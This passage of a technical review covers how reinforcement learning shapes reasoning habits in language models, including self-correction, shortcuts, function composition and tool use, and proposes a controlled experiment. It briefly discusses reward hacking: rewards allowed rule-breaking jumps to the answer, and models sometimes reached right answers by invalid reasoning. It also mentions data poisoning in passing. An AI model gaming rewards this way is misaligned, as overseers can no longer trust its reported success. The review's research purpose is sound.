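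Some separation is inevitable, because the network computes the next word from these activations, and they have to differ somewhere if one leads to "wait" and the other does not. In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers averaged the activations in each group and added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations as it wrote. This made both the base model and the fine-tuned model reflect more, and it raised accuracy by up to 12% on some benchmarks. Subtracting the difference instead shortened the output by more than 32% without much loss of accuracy. The base model therefore already had an internal direction that could trigger reflection, although it rarely reflected without the intervention. The fine-tuned model had learned by imitation, so the experiment does not show what reinforcement learning does to this direction.

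### Knowing that something is wrong and fixing it

An experiment on images comes closest to separating detecting errors from repairing them. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses BAGEL, a model that can both read and generate images. The model draws an image from a description, inspects the result, writes down what needs fixing and draws it again, up to three times. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 29,529 demonstrations, then applied reinforcement learning.

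| Version of BAGEL | Wrong images repaired | Right images spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, made to revise three times | 27.6% | 3.6% |
| Fine-tuned on demonstrations | 20.6% | 6.5% |
| Fine-tuned, made to revise three times | 28.8% | 9.7% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 64.9% | 8.8% |

With the same number of revisions, training on the demonstrations hardly improved the repair rate, while reinforcement learning more than doubled it. A probe that predicted from the activations whether an image was correct did about equally well in the base, fine-tuned and final models, scoring 0.80 to 0.82. The final model apparently had no better internal signal of whether an image was correct, but it became much better at fixing incorrect ones.

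The repairs were not new either. With 16 attempts per image, the fine-tuned model found a correct repair for 78% of the training images that had started out wrong. Fan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selected repairs that the model could already make. Their reward also gave credit for progress between revisions and penalised stopping too early, so the model was not trained on outcome reward alone.

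The 13 features that appeared during training do not contradict the flat probe scores, because the interpreted features concern how a model lays out a solution, while the probes measure information about whether something is wrong. Training could change the layout without changing that information, even in the same network. The improvement in flagging errors that Kou and colleagues measured in Olmo 3 therefore does not require a better internal error detector. Training may just have strengthened the link between an existing signal and the word "wait".

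## What happens when the whole training history is controlled?

Sampling from a base model can show that it has a habit but can't prove that it lacks one, and outsiders can't search most models' training data. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) calls a behaviour emergent if the model does not show it in ordinary step-by-step answers without special prompting. It counts backtracking and self-correction as emergent by this definition, but acknowledges that both are implicitly present in the pretraining data.

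Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small model from scratch on text they generated themselves. They know everything in the training data, so if a procedure appears after reinforcement learning and was not in that data, the model can't have copied it. They can also repeat pretraining with one thing changed, which would be far too expensive with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 Base.

### Shortcuts that were not in the data

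Abdulsalam and colleagues controlled the whole training history by training a model on an invented language of 20 symbols. Each symbol has one to three rules for replacing it with a longer string, such as q → imr. An expansion applies a rule forwards, and a contraction applies it backwards, turning imr into q. The pretraining data consisted of random chains of 5 to 50 steps, each a single expansion or contraction, with no goal. The model has about 38 million parameters, judging by its dimensions.

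In the reinforcement learning stage, the model received a string and had to reduce it to a given symbol, writing one step per line. It earned 1 point if the lines had the right format, each line continued from the one before, and the last ended in the target symbol. Otherwise it earned nothing. The reward did not depend on whether the steps obeyed the rules.

Responses were limited to 256 tokens, too few to solve many of the problems one contraction at a time. For example, a model limited to three lines might have to reduce bbimrgdg to b using the rules q → imr, j → gd, s → bb and b → sqjg.

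| Method | Working | Lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single steps | bbimrgdg → bbqgdg → bbqjg → sqjg → b | 4 |
| With a shortcut | bbimrgdg → bbqgdg → bbqjg → b | 3 |

The shortcut from bbqjg straight to b is valid because the rules allow both contractions it merges. Going from bbqjh to b would be invalid, because the rules turn bbqjh into sqjh, which can't be contracted further. A second kind of shortcut contracts two separate parts of the string at once, as in bbimrgdg → bbqjg.

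The pretrained model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems in both groups within 16 attempts. During training, it first became more reliable at single contractions, then began to merge them, and finally settled on a stable set of valid shortcuts that it reused.

The base model's score of zero is not very surprising, because the only method it had been taught could not fit within the limit. Training added a compressed procedure. With a higher limit, the base model might have solved some of these problems one step at a time.

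The origin of that procedure fits the composition account. GRPO can only reinforce what the model samples, so the first shortcuts must have been departures from the training data that the model produced by generalising or by mistake. During training, the model also drew each token from its five most likely options, so every token in those early shortcuts was already relatively likely when the model produced it.

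### Why training on successes alone fell behind

Abdulsalam and colleagues also ran rejection fine-tuning with the same problems, group size and optimiser. The model improved early on but then levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. The model trained with reinforcement learning mostly settled on valid shortcuts, although a correctly formatted jump from the starting string to the target earns full reward even if it breaks the rules.

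In theory, the two methods should start out in the same direction. With a reward of 0 or 1,

gradient of expected reward = P(success) × average of ∇ log π(response) over the successes

where π(response) is the probability of a response and ∇ log π(response) is the change in the weights that most quickly makes it more likely. Rejection fine-tuning follows the average on the right, so with unlimited samples and tiny steps it pushes the model the same way. If an invalid step occurs in 75% of all responses but only 50% of the successes, copying the successes pulls its rate down towards 50%.

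Here, however, each group had only four responses. Suppose two succeed, and an invalid step appears in one of them and in both failures. GRPO makes the step less likely, while rejection fine-tuning copies it along with the rest of the successful response. Abdulsalam and colleagues argue that repeatedly copying small samples lets bad steps accumulate.

### What pretraining had to supply

The researchers then varied the pretraining data through a setting called ρ, which controls how strongly the generator favours a contraction when one is available. If a string allows three expansions and one contraction, all otherwise equally weighted, the chance of a contraction is 1/4 when ρ is 1 and 4/7 when ρ is 4. A higher ρ makes contractions more common overall and makes them follow one another more often.

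Models pretrained with a low ρ never reliably developed shortcuts, while those with a higher ρ developed more of them, and sooner. To test whether the number of contractions or their occurrence in succession mattered, the researchers made a dataset with as many contractions as the ρ = 2 data but fewer in succession. The model trained on it behaved much like the one with ρ = 1. So to develop shortcuts, the base model needed to have seen contractions in succession, even though it had never seen two merged into one.

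This answer is much more precise than any we have for self-correction in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The reward was necessary because pretraining alone did not produce usable shortcuts. The sequences were also necessary, at least for this model and training recipe.

### Shortcuts in a pretrained language model

In such a small language, the model might have memorised particular strings. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore tried a similar task with Qwen3-4B, in which the model simplifies logical circuits. They replaced the gates' names with arbitrary tokens so that the model could not rely on what it already knew about the gates. Fine-tuning taught it what each gate does and how to remove one gate per step. GRPO then rewarded only the final answer, with a limit of 128 tokens.

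The fine-tuned model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that could be worked through one step at a time within the limit, but it rarely solved the 160 harder ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved 57 of those 160 within 16 attempts, and every solution used at least one valid shortcut.

In the table, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true", so Y ⊕ Y is always false.

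| Shortcut | Needed during GRPO? | Correct uses on new circuits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model must have learned operations rather than strings. It also extended them to a third case with the same structure. It never used the fourth shortcut, a standard law of logic that was very probably in Qwen3-4B's pretraining data. This is some evidence against the idea that GRPO only helped the model recall textbook rules, but we can't rule that idea out because the pretraining data is not public.

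### Problems just past the pretraining range

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on generated arithmetic word problems. They measured difficulty by the number of operations a problem needed. In their first experiment, they trained the base model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then used GRPO to train it on problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

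On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the first attempt but not pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. On harder problems, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42%. Pass@128 rose even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

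This may explain part of the disagreement over whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can do. Pretraining covers standard mathematics benchmarks well, so reinforcement learning may have little left to add there. If the problems are too hard, almost every attempt fails and GRPO has almost nothing to reinforce. The useful problems are those in between, which the base model sometimes solves, so even there training starts from occasional successes.

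In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the base model's exposure to a new context, meaning a different setting and vocabulary for the same underlying arithmetic. In pretraining, the new context appeared only in problems with two operations, while the familiar context appeared in problems with up to 20. Half of the reinforcement learning problems then used the new context.

| Share of pretraining in the new context | After reinforcement learning |
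| --- | --- |
| 0% | No transfer |
| 0.1% | No transfer |
| 1% | Transfer, even to problems with 20 operations |

If the shares refer to tokens, 1% exposure amounts to 100 million tokens, while the 10 million tokens at 0.1% were not enough. This threshold is unlikely to hold for every model and training setup. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, 8.3 million tokens of text containing habits such as backtracking were enough to change how Llama responded to reinforcement learning. But that model was much larger, had already been fully pretrained, and saw the text just before reinforcement learning.

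Mid-training also helped. With the same amount of computation, mid-training on the 11–14 range followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

Zhang and colleagues also tested rewards that gave credit for correct steps, to discourage right answers reached by invalid reasoning, which they regard as reward hacking. Adding this credit raised first-attempt accuracy by 4–5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations and reduced structural errors in the reasoning. The comparison slightly favours these rewards because the test also required correct steps, but it still shows that outcome reward left some faulty reasoning that a more detailed reward could remove.

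### Combining functions the model already knows

Researchers have less control over a pretrained model's training history, but they can teach it new skills and test whether reward leads it to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 string functions with meaningless names. One function puts brackets around each character, and another removes adjacent repeats. Removing repeats from "aab" and then adding brackets gives «a»«b», while the reverse order gives «a»«a»«b». The model first learned each function separately by rejection fine-tuning. It then saw only the functions' names and had to work out the result of applying several in a row.

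The researchers tested the model on functions that they had left out of the second stage:

| Second stage of training | Result on three functions in a row |
| --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | Gain of less than 1 point |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | From 5% to about 30% |

Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions also raised accuracy on combinations of four from 1% to 15%. Before this training, the model often ignored part of the combination or misunderstood how the functions fitted together. Afterwards, most of its errors were in applying a single function. The skill carried over to the game Countdown, provided the model had already learned the game's basic operations.

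The poor result for rejection fine-tuning agrees with that of Abdulsalam and colleagues, whose comparison is cleaner because they kept collecting new successes from the model as it changed. Yuan and colleagues describe their version as offline, so older samples may have contributed to the gap. Abdulsalam and colleagues also point out that Llama's pretraining probably contained many examples of combining functions. Reward may therefore have amplified a general skill that the model had not yet applied to these functions.

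Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a different result with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They disguised arithmetic by giving the numbers arbitrary names, and fine-tuned the model to solve two kinds of problem. They then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems, where each answer feeds into the next. The model improved substantially if the fine-tuning had included chains of two problems, but not at all if it had included only separate problems.

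The difference may be due to how often the model succeeded at the start. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model could apparently solve some of the time, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three or more. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, accuracy stayed below 3% with direct reinforcement learning. Supervised training on combinations raised it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. By contrast, Ma and Anand (2026) found in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* that supervised fine-tuning gave models the ability to combine functions in a program-writing task, but reinforcement learning did not extend that ability to longer combinations.

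Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested whether reward can produce a method that nobody demonstrated. Some problems gave a starting number and required the result of several steps, which suits working forwards. Others gave the result and required the starting number, which suits undoing the steps in reverse.

| Methods demonstrated | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
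| Forwards only, tested on finding the start | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backwards only, tested on finding the result | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| Both, tested on both kinds | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that had seen both methods learned which one to use for each kind of problem. The others did not invent the missing method. When the researchers changed the mix to 90% forward problems, the share of forward reasoning rose to match. A habit can thus become more common during training because the problems call for it more often, which may also explain some increases in self-checking.

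### Combination as a matter of probability

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that models can gain new abilities simply by making fewer mistakes in each step. In their example, raising the success rate on each of five independent steps from 30% to 70% raises the success rate on the whole problem from 0.24% to 17%.

They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations in four invented algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% were solved afterwards in at least one attempt in eight. Success on whole problems correlated strongly (0.69 to 0.96) with the product of the success rates on individual steps.

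However, 128 attempts are too few to show that these abilities are new. A problem that the model solves 0.24% of the time has a 73% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts, but only an 8% chance in 1,024. Wang and colleagues count a model as "incapable" of solving a problem if its success rate is below about 2.3%, a threshold high enough to include many problems that the model would solve with more attempts.

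After training only on single functions, Yuan and colleagues' model solved about 90% of those but fewer than 25% of pairs. If combining functions only meant avoiding mistakes in each, it would have solved about 81% of pairs (0.9²). Some of the shortfall could come from the longer strings that the first function produces. But the model tended to ignore part of the combination, which suggests that it had not learned to chain the functions at all. Wang and colleagues' problems look like ordinary sums with unfamiliar symbols, so their models may already have learned to work through them in order.

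### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies tested self-correction. The most direct test would be to remove every example of correction from pretraining, train with an outcome reward alone, and measure whether the model begins to correct its own mistakes. No published study seems to have done this.

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) came close to controlling the whole training history in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. They trained models with 17 million parameters from scratch on Countdown. One model learned from the full records of a search algorithm, including its dead ends, while the other learned only from the correct solutions in those records. They then trained both models with GRPO.

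The model trained on examples with dead ends improved to nearly 70%, above the search algorithm's 57%, and its search became less like the algorithm's. The other model's first-attempt accuracy rose to about 42%, but the problems it now solved on the first attempt were ones it had previously solved within 64 attempts. Its answers also became less varied, so extra attempts helped less than before.

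The second model was suited to the missing experiment because its training data contained no abandoned attempts. But Qin and colleagues' main analysis measures how many problems the model solved, not whether it began to abandon and restart attempts after GRPO. The model's gains suggest that it mostly learned to find solutions directly, which would make backtracking unnecessary.

*Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers a looser parallel. It applied GRPO to existing models and gave them incorrect solutions to mathematics problems in Korean, which they did not learn to correct. The study attributes this to the models' weak Korean reasoning, but it did not control their pretraining, so it can't show what was missing.

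Even a clean grammar can contain something like correction. In one of Abdulsalam and colleagues' sample pretraining chains, the generator expands b into fe and changes it back three lines later. The reversal is random rather than a response to a mistake, but a model could learn from such chains that steps are reversible. Researchers running a removal experiment would have to decide whether such reversals count as correction.

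### From shortcuts to self-correction

The procedures that appeared in the rewrite grammar were shortcuts, which leave out steps. Self-correction adds steps, so a tight token limit that rewards shortcuts would penalise it. Self-correction also requires a model to respond to a mistake it has already made. The shortcuts show that outcome reward can produce a procedure that was not in the training data, but they do not show that it would produce self-correction.

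The models trained from scratch are also thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek-V3 Base. A larger model might combine skills more readily, or need less exposure to them. Generated problems have exact answers and few possible moves, so useful variations are easier to find by chance than in open-ended mathematics. Even so, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that a model's scores stayed near zero on generated problems that needed a different kind of solution, although the model could combine skills it had learned through reinforcement learning.

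A procedure that seems reliable in training can also fail to carry over to harder problems. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find the inputs that would produce a given output. On the kind of problem it had trained on, the model worked backwards systematically in 85% of responses and reached about 90% accuracy. On the three hardest test sets, it worked backwards systematically less than half the time and often tried every possibility instead. Its accuracy on the most unfamiliar set was 6%. Adding simpler, single-solution problems to the training nearly doubled its use of systematic reasoning on harder problems.

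None of these models had a tool to call, so tool use remains untested under these conditions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising skills separately was not enough to teach models to combine them, while practising combinations also improved the separate skills. The paper suggests that the same applies to agents that must use the result of one tool call to choose the next. To test this, researchers would need a model whose pretraining data they had searched for tool calls, code with printed output, and anything else that resembles a request followed by a result.

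## How should an experiment separate the explanations?

Separating the four accounts takes several tests on the same models, because most tests give the same result under at least two accounts. The experiments need to vary both the pretraining data, to test where a habit came from, and the reward, to test why it grew.

### What each account predicts

In the table, "growth" means an increase in the habit during reinforcement learning, averaged over repeated runs. An asterisk marks a prediction that another account in the same column shares.

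| Account | Base rate | Random reward | Relevant pretraining data removed | Loss normalisation changed | Fresh test problems | Large-k sampling from the base model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Created | Zero*, parts missing | Little or no growth* | Growth remains* | Growth remains* | Accuracy gain remains* | Habit not found* |
| Composed | Zero*, parts present | Little or no growth* | Growth remains if the parts do* | Growth remains* | Accuracy gain remains* | Habit rarely or never found* |
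| Amplified | Above zero, perhaps very low | Little or no growth* | Growth stops or starts later | Growth remains* | Accuracy gain remains* | Habit found |
| Artefact | Any | Growth often remains | Apparent growth may remain* | Growth shrinks if length caused it | Accuracy gain disappears if answers leaked | No clear prediction |

Changing the loss rule or the test problems can expose an artefact but can't separate the other three accounts. Separating those requires knowing how the base model behaves and what it was trained on.

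The "created" and "composed" explanations differ only in whether the base model already has the parts of the behavior. For self-correction, these parts include judging whether a step is right, redoing it and replacing the old value. Any model that solves arithmetic problems can redo a step, so there is probably no model that earns rewards but has none of the parts. An experiment can therefore realistically test only whether one particular part was missing.

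A control with random rewards can fail to reveal an artefact of the loss rule. For example, dividing the loss by response length lengthens responses mainly when right and wrong answers differ in length. When rewards are random, the rewarded and penalised responses have the same average length, so the effect cancels. A habit that grew because of the loss rule could then stop growing and so seem to depend on correctness. A study therefore needs a control that changes the loss rule as well as one that randomises the rewards.

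Two explanations can also be true at once. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in most of its responses before training, and random rewards made it do so more often, so the habit was inherited and its growth was a training artefact. Researchers should report separately whether a habit existed before training and what made it grow.

Testing models on new problems is better than checking old ones for leaks. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, found that a model's answers to a question resemble each other more if the question appeared in its reinforcement learning. Their detector averaged 0.70 across eight models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is too weak to rule out that a particular question was used in reinforcement learning, and the method does not test for leaks in pretraining.

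### Scoring repairs in a generated world

A full study of self-correction is easiest with small models and generated text, because the experimenter writes every document. Zhang and colleagues built much of what the study needs for their exposure experiments on 100-million-parameter models. They used separate problems for each training stage and a parser that checks the value of every step in a solution and the quantities it depends on. The parser would also have to track any quantity that the model states twice and record whether the second value is right.

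The experimenter starts with correct partial solutions and makes a copy of each with one wrong value. The model continues both versions without an added "Wait,". The altered copies give the repair rate, which is how often the model fixes the error, and the unaltered ones give the damage rate, which is how often it makes correct work wrong. The parser can calculate the same two rates for the model's own mistakes.

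The test needs both planted errors and the model's own errors, because a model may handle the two differently. Planted errors are useful because they stay the same throughout training. If training makes the model better at getting steps right the first time, its own mistakes become fewer and probably harder to correct, which could hide an improvement in self-correction.

The repair rate also combines two skills, deciding to try again and producing a better attempt, which *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) treats separately. A model that revises 20% of its errors and gets half of those revisions right has a repair rate of 10%, as does a model that revises 50% and gets a fifth of those right. Reporting how often a model revises its errors and how often those revisions are right shows which skill training changed.

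### How much does "never observed" prove?

Before reinforcement learning, the experimenter measures how often the model already shows the habit, using the same prompt, temperature and response limit that training will use. If the habit doesn't appear in the samples, its rate may still be above zero, so the experimenter reports an upper bound.

If a habit occurs independently at a rate of λ per token, the chance of seeing none in N tokens is e^(−λN), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/N. Kou and colleagues found no "wait" in 424,454 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, so the rate is below about 0.007 per thousand tokens with one-sided 95% confidence. At that limit, a training run that samples 500 million tokens would still contain the word about 3,500 times.

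This bound is too tight if uses of the word cluster in a few responses. Suppose the 424,454 tokens came from 800 responses. Finding no "wait" in any of them means fewer than about 0.4% of responses contain it. If each response containing the word used it ten times, the rate could be as high as 0.07 per thousand tokens, ten times the simple bound.

To show that a training run had no existing habit to amplify, an experiment has to check more base-model responses than the run will sample. If it checks only the same number and never finds the habit, the run could still be expected to contain up to three examples. Lowering that limit to 0.1 takes 30 times as many responses, which is feasible for a 100-million-parameter model but very expensive for one the size of DeepSeek-V3 Base.

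The experimenter can estimate the rate of a single word, such as "wait", with less computation by averaging the probability that the model assigns to it at each position in its sampled text. This works even if the word never appears in the samples. It doesn't work directly for a repair, which spans many tokens and can take many forms. For repairs, the experimenter can draw 1,024 continuations of each planted error and check whether any of them corrects it, using the unaltered copies to estimate how often values change by chance.

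### Three versions of the same pretraining

The next step is to pretrain models on three versions of the same corpus. In the full version, one solution in ten contains a mistake followed by a correction. The second version keeps 1% of those examples, and the third keeps none.

Deleting the examples would also change the amount of text. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) tested pretraining on solutions with mistakes and corrections. It gave every model the same number of tokens, so those that saw more corrections saw fewer problems. A better control replaces each mistake and repair with the correct value, stated twice. The three corpora then have the same problems and nearly the same length, and every model learns that a solution can return to an earlier quantity.

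If the solutions average 300 tokens, a corpus of 10 billion tokens contains about 33 million solutions. The full version has 3.3 million corrections and the 1% version has 33,000. A model that matched the 1% version's correction rate would correct itself in about one response in 1,000, so a run that samples a million responses would contain about 1,000 examples to reinforce.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* hypothesises that a model needs a critical amount of reflection from pretraining before later training can turn it into a capable reasoner. Testing three levels of exposure to reflection could show whether a threshold exists in the range tested, but locating it would take more levels.

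All three corpora should teach the parts separately, for example through short exercises in checking calculations. A fourth corpus could leave out both these exercises and the corrections, to test whether reward can make up for a missing part.

### Crossing the data with the rewards

Each pretrained model then goes through five kinds of training on the same questions:

- GRPO with a reward for the right answer
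- GRPO with a coin toss
- GRPO with a reward for layout only
- GRPO with a reward for the right answer, but with the loss divided by a constant instead of the response length
- rejection fine-tuning, with new correct answers collected from the model as it changes

The experiment should use questions that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. The response limit must be long enough for a second attempt.

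Comparing GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains only on successful responses, tests whether learning from failures matters. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* predicts that rejection fine-tuning will do poorly because it copies whole responses, without separating credit for the decision to retry from credit for the new attempt. But GRPO doesn't separate them within a response either. If GRPO does better, it is probably because it compares successes with failures.

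With three pretraining seeds per corpus and four seeds for each kind of training, the study has nine pretrained models and 180 later runs. The four runs from one pretrained model share its peculiarities, so for each kind of training, the twelve runs per corpus provide only three independent observations of the corpus's effect. Researchers should report the average across runs, since Mao and colleagues found that runs with random rewards can differ enormously. They should also publish their predictions and exclusion rules before they start.

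### Which results would support which account?

Suppose that rewarding right answers raises the repair rate from 5% to 40% in models that saw all the corrections, and from 0.1% to 35% in models that saw 1% of them. Suppose also that models that saw none stay at zero, and that random and layout-only rewards leave the repair rate unchanged on average. These results would be strong evidence for amplification and would show that both the corrections and the reward for right answers were necessary in this setting.

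Composition is the better explanation if the models that saw no corrections also reach 30% and an exhaustive search of their base versions found no repairs. The case for composition is stronger if those base models could already do the separate exercises. If models without the checking exercises also learn to repair mistakes, the reward has supplied a part that pretraining did not, which is the closest this design can come to showing creation.

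If growth in tool use or self-correction were a training artefact, it would be similar under random or layout-only rewards, or it would depend on dividing by length. The model could also use words like "wait" more often without making more repairs.

A failure to learn is harder to interpret. Models that saw no corrections might fail to learn self-correction because reinforcement learning had no habit to amplify, or because they were too small or trained too briefly. To find out which, the experimenter can fine-tune the same models on a few hundred corrections and repeat the reinforcement learning. If they now improve, they probably failed before because they lacked the habit.

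### Keywords, judges and model families

Pretrained language models write in too many ways for a parser to handle, so researchers count phrases or ask another model to label behaviour. Phrase counts can fall while a habit continues. During Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown training, Qwen2.5-3B at first wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without comment. It was still rejecting wrong answers, but a search for verification phrases would have missed this.

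An AI judge's results need correcting for its mistakes. If the judge catches a share s of real revisions and wrongly flags a share f of other sentences,

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

Human readers need to check samples from both models, without knowing which is which, because a judge's error rate can change with training. Suppose a judge flags 12% of sentences both before and after training, and catches 80% of real revisions in both cases. If it wrongly flags 10% of other sentences before training and 4% afterwards, the true rate of revisions has risen from about 3% to about 11%. Kou and colleagues used a panel of ten annotators who agreed on each label through discussion. Independent labels would also show how often people disagree.

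Model families also differ in their pretraining data, templates and response to random rewards, so a result from Qwen alone may be particular to Qwen. Even the generated study should use a second kind of problem, because a habit that helps in long arithmetic chains may be useless elsewhere.

### Why a filter for corrections will leak

Web text is a harder test because nobody knows where all the corrections are. They occur in forum replies, errata, revised proofs and dialogue in novels. Gandhi and colleagues used a language model to classify 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text and found that verification and backtracking were infrequent. Even so, if 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus shows correction, that is a billion tokens, and a filter that catches 99% of them leaves 10 million. That is more than the 8.3 million tokens that changed Llama's response to reinforcement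 learning, though Llama was trained on those all at once, just before the reinforcement learning began.

The corrections may also be only a few words long. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which tried to keep medical knowledge out of models, found that models learn effectively from short passages within documents. Removing whole documents to catch such passages also discards a lot of harmless text. Filtering individual tokens is more precise, but the filter has to remove each mistake along with its correction, because a model trained on uncorrected mistakes learns to carry on from wrong steps.

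*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites research on data poisoning in which the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, so a larger model trained on more text needs a more accurate filter. The paper tests an alternative to filtering that confines unwanted knowledge to a removable part of the network. In one case, 144 million unlabelled tokens of unwanted text had only as much effect as 965,000 tokens would have had in ordinary training. Nobody knows whether self-correction, which draws on general skills, can be confined in the same way.

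*Deep Ignorance* (2025) shows that large filtering experiments are possible. It filtered pretraining data to remove hazardous biological knowledge, then compared filtered and unfiltered models trained on 550 billion tokens each. The stronger filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Late in training, documents rejected by a milder filter were replaced with scientific ones that had passed a second check, which kept the amount of science similar. A study of correction would need similar replacements, because removing a lot of mathematics along with the corrections would weaken the model in other ways.

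The experiment should then test whether passages of correction leaked through the filter. If the filter worked, the model should assign much lower probability than an unfiltered model does to unseen passages of correction, but about the same probability to other mathematical text.

### Tracing a habit back to documents

Influence functions offer a way to look for the source of a habit without training a new model for each candidate. They estimate how a measure f of the model's behaviour would change if one training example, z, counted slightly more:

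influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the example, ∇f is the gradient of the measure, and H is the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. H is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on about 17,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. They also removed individual sentences and calculated how much each example's influence changed. Sentences in which DeepSeek-R1 looked for another approach after reaching a right answer had a positive influence on both mathematics and code.

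Their measure was the average log-probability of 100 correct answers, so the result concerns accuracy rather than self-correction. A study of self-correction could plant an error and take the log-probability of correcting it minus the log-probability of carrying it forward. The method would also have to work on pretraining data, which is far larger and was seen by the model while its weights were changing much more.

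A high influence score doesn't show that removing a document would remove the habit. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) describes an attempt to make a small model less toxic by dropping the highest-scoring documents. Dropping the top 10% reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Dropping half reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and isolated odd tokens. Targeting small groups of tokens instead cut toxicity four- to tenfold.

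Matlin and colleagues also note that the most influential documents for a fact often don't state it. The most influential documents for self-correction might likewise be plain arithmetic, which a model needs to correct its mistakes. Attribution can therefore help identify which documents to remove, but the evidence has to come from retraining the model without them.

### Adapting the design to tool use

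To study tool use, the experimenter removes tool calls and any code followed by its output, rather than corrections. The experimenter should train some models without the tool and test every model both with and without it, because Ma and colleagues found that much of the apparent benefit of tool training was improvement in answers given without the tool.

The experiment should use a tool that the model can't have seen before. An invented command could look up numbers in a table that changes with every question, so that the model can't remember or calculate the result. The prompt has to explain the command, or the model will almost never produce it, but including a worked example encourages the model to copy it. Before training, the experimenter should therefore measure how often the model calls the tool under prompts that give different amounts of help.

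Another control is a sham tool that accepts the same command but returns an entry from the wrong table. If calls become just as common with the sham tool as with the real one, the usefulness of the results did not cause the increase. To find out whether the model uses what the tool returns, the experimenter can alter a returned number during testing and check whether the final answer changes to match.

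Ma and colleagues also split the benefit of tool calls into three factors:

answers fixed by calling = share of questions failed without the tool × how often the model calls on those × how often a call then leads to a right answer

Suppose the model needs the tool on 40% of questions, calls it on 50% of those, and the call fixes the answer in 30% of those cases. Calling then fixes 6% of all questions. If training changes these rates to 20%, 80% and 37.5%, the model calls more often when it needs help and does better when it calls, but the total is still 6% because it needs the tool on fewer questions.

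### Cost and cheaper substitutes

Pretraining is commonly estimated to take six operations per parameter per token, so pretraining the nine small models would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations in total. The 180 later runs would together take about the same number if each sampled a million responses of 300 tokens. Pretraining one 7-billion-parameter model on Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would take about 2,500 times as many operations as the whole study.

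Repeating only Olmo 3's mid-training would take much less compute than repeating its pretraining, because it used about a sixtieth as many tokens. Researchers could start from the released pretraining checkpoint, run the mid-training with all the reasoning traces, 1% of them or none, and then train each resulting model with the same rewards. This would be the most direct test of where Olmo 3's reflection came from, although the pretraining data would still contain examples of people correcting themselves.

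Comparing saved checkpoints takes even less compute. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and compared three kinds of later training from successive checkpoints. Such comparisons can show when a model becomes ready to learn a habit, but they can't isolate the role of one kind of text, because later checkpoints have learned more of everything. Mao and colleagues train two checkpoints on the same stored answers and rewards, which at least removes differences in what the models sample.

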